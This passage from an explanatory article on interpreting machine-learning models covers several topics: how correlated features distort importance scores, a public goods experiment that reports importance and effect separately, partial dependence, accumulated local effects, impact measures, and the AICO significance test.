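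Shuffling before retraining can produce too many false alarms. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added noise features that were correlated with the real ones but contributed nothing further. A test that should have given false alarms 5% of the time flagged these features much more often in many settings. When replacement values preserved the correlations, the rate was close to 5%. Hooker and colleagues therefore consider it best to draw realistic replacement values and train a new model on them, although this takes the most computation.

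### Reweighting the training data

Neither remedy changes how the original trees choose their splits, and correlation can distort that choice too. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, give an example in which gain ranks irrelevant features above relevant ones. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and three other features have no effect. All five features have a variance of 1. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.5, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.8. All three irrelevant features had higher average gain than x₁ and x₂ across 1,000 random forests.

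The covariances with the outcome explain this. The covariance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for x₁ and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for an irrelevant feature, which is correlated with both real features. Gain at the root grows with the square of the covariance, so it is about 14% higher for the irrelevant feature. If x₁ and x₂ also have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their covariances with the outcome rise to 1.8 and they rank first again.

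Fröhlich and colleagues respond by weighting the training examples. Before comparing splits at a node, their forest calculates a separate set of weights for each candidate feature to make that feature independent of the others. Examples with unusual combinations, such as a high x₁ and a low x₃, get larger weights. In an ideally weighted sample, an irrelevant feature no longer covaries with the outcome, while x₁ keeps its own effect.

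Large weights on a few examples make the estimates noisy, so the method lets users set a minimum effective sample size. A high minimum keeps the weights nearly equal and favours accurate predictions, while a low one removes more of the correlation and makes the features with real effects easier to identify. In simulations, the weighted forests consistently improved the importance scores. They predicted about as well as ordinary forests on similar data, and often better on data with a different distribution.

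Weighting the examples cannot separate two features that are exact copies, because the features do not differ in any example. No set of weights can therefore show whether tenants pay for size or for rooms.

### What a score of zero means

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, September 2026) classifies importance methods by how they define an irrelevant feature. One of its examples is the simplest form of the model above, with x₂ = x₁ and a prediction of ½·x₁ + ½·x₂. Each feature is irrelevant in the sense that it adds no information to the other, but both are relevant to the function because changing either input alone changes the output.

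The table applies this distinction to the scores for size and rooms in the two-tree forest.

| Score | What a zero means | Size and rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Split count, total gain | No split on the feature reduced the training error | Above zero |
| Permutation importance | Shuffling the feature does not change the average error | Above zero |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | The model ignores the feature, except in rare cases where effects cancel | Above zero |
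| Conditional permutation | The model gets nothing from the feature that the others do not supply | Zero |
| Deleting and retraining | A new model can predict as well without the feature | Zero |

We can infer little about the data from a gain of zero. Raskutti and colleagues point out that two identical features can both have gains above zero, or only one can, depending on how the algorithm breaks ties. They find no general guarantee that a feature's gain reflects either its own association with the outcome or the information it adds to the other features.

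They also simulated data with 18 features, of which 12 were noise and six formed three pairs of near copies. Both members of each pair contributed equally to the outcome. Permutation importance, calculated on the true function, was high for the copies, and so was gain in a fitted tree. When they deleted one feature at a time, all six copies scored about as low as the noise features.

A feature can also have a causal effect even if deleting it does not change the model's accuracy. Suppose builders add a room when the floor area is larger, and tenants pay only for the number of rooms. A model that has the number of rooms predicts rent equally well without floor area, yet building a larger flat would still raise the rent.

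## A public goods experiment that reports importance and effect separately

Researchers can separate features that usually move together by setting their values in an experiment. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) did this in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* to find out when punishment helps groups cooperate. They reported each feature's importance to their models separately from the direction and size of its influence.

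In a public goods game, each player gets 20 coins per round and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiply the fund and divide it equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. Some versions let players pay to take coins away from others, which can deter free riders but leaves both players with fewer coins.

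Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 rules at once, including group size, the number of rounds, and whether players could chat. A total of 7,100 people played under 360 sets of conditions. The games came in pairs with identical rules, except that only one game in each pair allowed punishment. In the first wave, the researchers ran each set of conditions once to cover as many as possible. In the second, they drew 20 new sets of rules at random and, under each set, ran about ten games that allowed punishment and about ten that did not.

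The outcome was efficiency, a group's earnings as a percentage of what it would have earned if everyone had contributed everything and nobody had punished or rewarded anyone. Alsobay and colleagues used five models to predict the efficiency of games with punishment, based on the rules and the efficiency of the matching games without punishment. They trained the models on 150 pairs from the first wave and tested them on the 20 new sets of rules.

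| Model | Typical error (RMSE, percentage points) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 4.52 | 53% |
| Linear regression | 5.22 | 38% |
| Random forest | 5.40 | 33% |
| Neural network | 5.80 | 23% |
| XGBoost | 6.33 | 8% |
| Always predicting the first-wave average | 6.61 | 0% |

The elastic net, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, here also included the products of all pairs of features. It was the only model that reliably beat the constant prediction when Alsobay and colleagues resampled the 20 test cases. The tuned XGBoost model had ten trees with two levels of splits, and its importance scores come from a model with little predictive power.

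### Why the study used two measures

Alsobay and colleagues used permutation importance to find which rules the predictions depended on. They shuffled each rule's values among the 20 test cases 30 times and recorded the average rise in RMSE. In the elastic net, shuffling communication raised the error by 60%. The next most important rule was framing (whether coins start in the players' pockets or in the fund), which raised the error by 18% when shuffled. Shuffling the number of rounds raised it by 11.5%, and shuffling the option to reward other players raised it by 4.6%.

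SHAP values showed the direction and size of each rule's effect on the predictions, in units of efficiency. Alsobay and colleagues wanted to measure both importance and effect because a feature may be important without having a consistent effect, and vice versa. Communication and a higher return on contributions raised predicted efficiency throughout, but the return's effect was too small to matter for accuracy. The effect of framing had no consistent direction. Starting the coins in the fund raised predicted efficiency when players could contribute any amount, but lowered it when they had to contribute all or nothing.

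Communication had the highest permutation importance in all five models. The order of the other rules varied between models, but the directions of their SHAP values were largely consistent. An analyst could therefore be fairly confident that communication makes punishment more effective, but not that framing matters more than the number of rounds.

Alsobay and colleagues call communication "roughly three times more important than any other factor" in the version published in *Science*, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026). This ratio compares rises in RMSE, 60% for communication and 18% for framing, and it depends on the error measure. Mean squared error rises by 156% (1.6² − 1) and 39%, a ratio of 4 to 1.

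The ratio of the effects is probably smaller. If a yes/no rule applies to half the games, shuffling it raises the mean squared error by half the average squared effect. The elastic net's mean squared error is 4.52², or 20.4, so the typical effects are roughly

communication: √(2 × 1.56 × 20.4) ≈ 8 points

framing: √(2 × 0.39 × 20.4) ≈ 4 points

This makes the effect of communication about twice as large, not three times. The calculation is rough because it assumes the effects are unrelated to the model's errors, and there are only 20 test cases. It also leaves out any benefit of communication that shows up in the games without punishment, since their efficiency is an input to the model.

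### The effects measured directly

Because the games came in pairs, Alsobay and colleagues could measure the effect of punishment without a model. They used normalised efficiency, which is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything. Ordinary efficiency is harder to compare across games, because a group that contributes nothing scores 50% if the game doubles the fund but 25% if the game quadruples it.

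| | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% of coins | 80% | +7 points |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% of coins | 82% | +8 points |
| Normalised efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
| Normalised efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Least favourable rules, second wave | 0.72 | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| Most favourable rules, second wave | 0.63 | 0.81 | +0.18 |

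Punishment made people contribute more but left groups slightly worse off on average, though the 95% interval for the second wave just includes zero (−0.087 to 0.001). The last two rows probably exaggerate the extremes. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that 37% of the variation in the second wave's effects comes from real differences between the sets of rules and the rest from sampling error.

The importance lists could not have supplied these numbers. The lists omit punishment because every prediction is for a game that allows it. Alsobay and colleagues do not give a matching figure for communication, such as the average effect of punishment with chat minus the average effect without it. Their data would allow that comparison, and a fitted model can also be used to estimate effects in several other ways.

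### Contrasts and partial dependence

The simplest effect size is the difference in predictions when a feature changes from one stated value to another, as one person's answers did in the census model. Suppose a random forest predicts the following efficiencies for games with punishment.

| | Short game | Long game |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 60% | 60% |
| Chat | 70% | 90% |

Allowing chat raises the prediction by 10 points in a short game and by 30 in a long one. These effects are in the units of the model's output. For a classifier, those units may be log-odds or probability, and the analyst should say which.

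A contrast applies only to the change it was computed for. A tree's output changes in steps, so going from 10 rounds to 11 may leave the prediction the same while going from 11 to 12 changes it a lot. Dividing the difference between 5 and 25 rounds by 20 would give an average effect per round that may not hold for any single round.

Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in the same 2001 paper as gradient boosting, averages over the whole dataset:

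partial dependence of feature j at value v = (1/n)·Σ f(v, other features of example i)

Suppose the data contain three short games and one long one. With chat switched on in all four, the model's predictions are 70, 70, 70 and 90, an average of 75. With chat switched off, all four are 60. The average effect of chat is 15 points, regardless of which games had chat in the data. Unlike mean absolute SHAP, this difference doesn't shrink when few examples have the feature. For the garden in the rent tree, it would be the full 300 euros.

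The average can hide opposite effects. Suppose starting the coins in the fund raises efficiency by 4 points in half the games and lowers it by 4 points in the other half. The partial dependence curve for framing would be flat, although shuffling the framing variable would still raise the elastic net's error by about 18%. Plotting one curve per game, or separate averages for the two contribution types, would reveal the opposite effects.

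Correlated features cause a different problem because partial dependence, like shuffling, evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, demonstrated this with 200 examples in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². A tree with 100 leaves fitted the data, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ was far too high at small values of x₁, because the tree overestimated the outcome when x₁ was small and x₂ was large.

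Most rules in the public goods experiment varied independently, which makes partial dependence safer there. One exception is the return that each player gets per coin contributed, because its allowed values depended on group size. Alsobay and colleagues excluded games with a return of 0.2 in a group of four, for example, because each coin in the fund would become only 0.8 coins. Computing partial dependence at 0.2 would still include the model's predictions for such games.

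### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), changes a feature only by small steps. The analyst divides the feature's range into intervals with similar numbers of examples. For each example in an interval, the model makes one prediction with the feature at the upper end and one with it at the lower end. The average difference is the local effect, and adding up the local effects from left to right gives the curve:

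ALE at x = Σ over intervals up to x of [ average of f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features) ] − constant

The constant centres the curve on zero, so only differences between points on it have a meaning.

In Apley's example, one interval runs from x₁ = 0.2 to x₁ = 0.3. For an example with x₂ = 0.27, a perfect model predicts 0.3 + 0.27² at the upper end and 0.2 + 0.27² at the lower end. The difference is 0.1, which is exactly the effect of x₁. Comparing real examples near 0.3 with those near 0.2 would give about 0.15, because x₂ is also higher in the first group. In Apley's tree, the ALE curves came close to the true effects of both features. They also take less computation, because ALE needs two predictions per example, while partial dependence needs one for every point on the curve.

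Small steps do not help with yes/no features, because the only possible step is the whole change from no to yes. Strong interactions are also a problem. Apley considers a model that predicts x₁·x₂, where both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with each other. The ALE curve for x₁ is ρ·(x₁² − 1). With a correlation of 0.8, it rises by 3.2 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2. But for an example with x₂ = −1, the same change lowers the prediction by 2. The partial dependence curve is flat and describes that example no better. Apley concludes that nobody should interpret such curves without also looking at the interaction.

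| Method | What it gives | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Change in a prediction between two stated values | Other values or examples can give other answers, and the changed example may be unrealistic |
| Partial dependence | Average prediction at each value | Correlated features, and effects in opposite directions |
| Accumulated local effects | Sum of average changes over small steps | Yes/no features, and strong interactions |

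All three results are in the units of the model's output, but condensing a curve into one number can lose those units. Zhu and Apley (2025) build an importance score from local effects in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. The score avoids unrealistic examples and does not fall when features are correlated. They argue that the score for x₁ in a model such as b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ should not depend on x₂, because a one-unit change in x₁ always moves the prediction by b₁. But when a feature's effect is additive, their score is the variance of that effect. In the rent tree, this variance equals the gain per flat, so size still ranks first.

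*Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (Okoli, 2023) reports effects in the outcome's units. Okoli's R package, `ale`, reports measures such as the range of an ALE curve, which would be 300 euros for the garden. It also resamples the data to compute confidence intervals. Most ALE software with such intervals keeps the model fixed, so the intervals omit the uncertainty from training. For small datasets, which by Okoli's estimate include most of those with fewer than 2,000 rows, the package can also retrain the model on each resample.

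### Importance for a model and impact on the outcome

Contrasts and curves describe a fitted model, so they can differ between two equally accurate models. In *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020) therefore distinguish a feature's importance, its usefulness for prediction, from its impact, its isolated effect on the outcome. They argue that people routinely mistake importance for impact when they want to know, for example, which treatments help patients recover.

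Parr and colleagues computed mean absolute SHAP values for four models of Boston house prices. The random forest, the boosted trees and a support vector machine each explained more than 85% of the variance in held-out data. Both tree ensembles ranked the number of rooms and a measure of the residents' social status highest, but the forest gave the number of rooms much more weight. The support vector machine reversed the order of these two features. All the models described the same houses, so at most one of these rankings could match the features' impact on prices.

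The StratImpact method estimates a partial dependence curve from the data without using a model's predictions. It groups examples that are similar in every other feature and measures how the outcome changes with the feature of interest. Impact is the average height of the curve, measured from the feature's lowest value, with each distinct value weighted equally. Importance instead weights the values by how often they occur. In bulldozer auctions, the year of manufacture affects the prices of both older and newer machines, but the newer ones dominate the importance score because they account for most sales.

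Parr and colleagues illustrate impact with the formula y = x₁² + x₂ + 100, where both features run from 0 to 3. Over that range, x₁² averages 3 and x₂ averages 1.5, a ratio of 2 to 1. Averaging each term's distance from its mean, as SHAP does, gives a ratio of roughly 3 to 1.

Neither ratio is the only correct one. Raising either feature from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the outcome. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds 5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and raising it from 0 to 3 adds 9 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. An impact score is in the outcome's units, but when an effect is curved, a reader still needs to know which change the score describes.

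Parr and colleagues took each method's top-ranked feature for predicting bulldozer prices and trained a random forest on that feature alone. The forests trained on the top features from SHAP and permutation importance had about twice the error of the one trained on StratImpact's top feature. This shows that a method can find predictive features without using a trained model. Like the similar tests of Local MDI+ and unbiased gain, the experiment does not confirm the sizes of the scores. Parr and colleagues acknowledge that they use importance as a proxy for impact because nobody knows the true impacts in real data.

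Zhu and Apley, by contrast, hold that a score can only be expected to interpret the model at hand, and they attribute a misleading result from a poor model to the model rather than the score. StratImpact still relies partly on a model, because it uses a decision tree to form its groups.

### A significance test for a feature's contribution

None of the usual importance scores comes with a test of whether a feature contributes anything at all. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, provide one that works for any trained model. For each example in a test set, AICO replaces the feature's value with a reference value and records how much the loss rises:

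feature effect for one example = loss with the feature masked − loss with its real value

The reference value is usually the average for a continuous feature and the opposite answer for a yes/no feature. The importance score is the median of these differences over the test set.

If a feature is useless, masking it should raise the loss for no more than about half of the examples. AICO counts the rises and calculates how likely a count at least that high would be if the feature were useless. With 100 examples and even odds, 65 or more rises would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Giesecke and colleagues add a random element to the test so that its false alarm rate exactly matches the chosen level, such as 5%, even in small samples. The confidence interval contains the values of the median that the test would not reject. The method is fast because it doesn't retrain the model, but its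 results apply only to that model.

Giesecke and colleagues tried AICO on ensembles of gradient-boosted models for credit scoring and found that several features describing past payments and social factors were significant.

The AICO paper describes the size of the difference in loss as a feature's effect size, but this difference measures a change in performance. In the rent tree, masking the garden makes every prediction wrong by 300 euros and masking size makes every prediction wrong by 200, so the scores are 90,000 and 40,000 squared euros. Their ratio is 2.25 to 1, while the ratio of the errors in euros is 1.5 to 1. Unlike gain and permutation importance, AICO ranks the garden first, because it changes the entry for every flat, however rare gardens are. With the logarithmic loss common in classification, the score would not be in euros or percentage points.

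The median also does not reflect effects limited to a minority of examples. A feature scores zero if it greatly improves the predictions for a tenth of the examples and leaves the others unchanged.

A feature can also change predictions without improving them, as the survey weight does in the census model. Suppose a forest has learned from noise to add 10 euros to the predicted rent of flats with an even house number. AICO would correctly find that this feature contributes nothing to accuracy, and a contrast that it raises the prediction by 10 euros.
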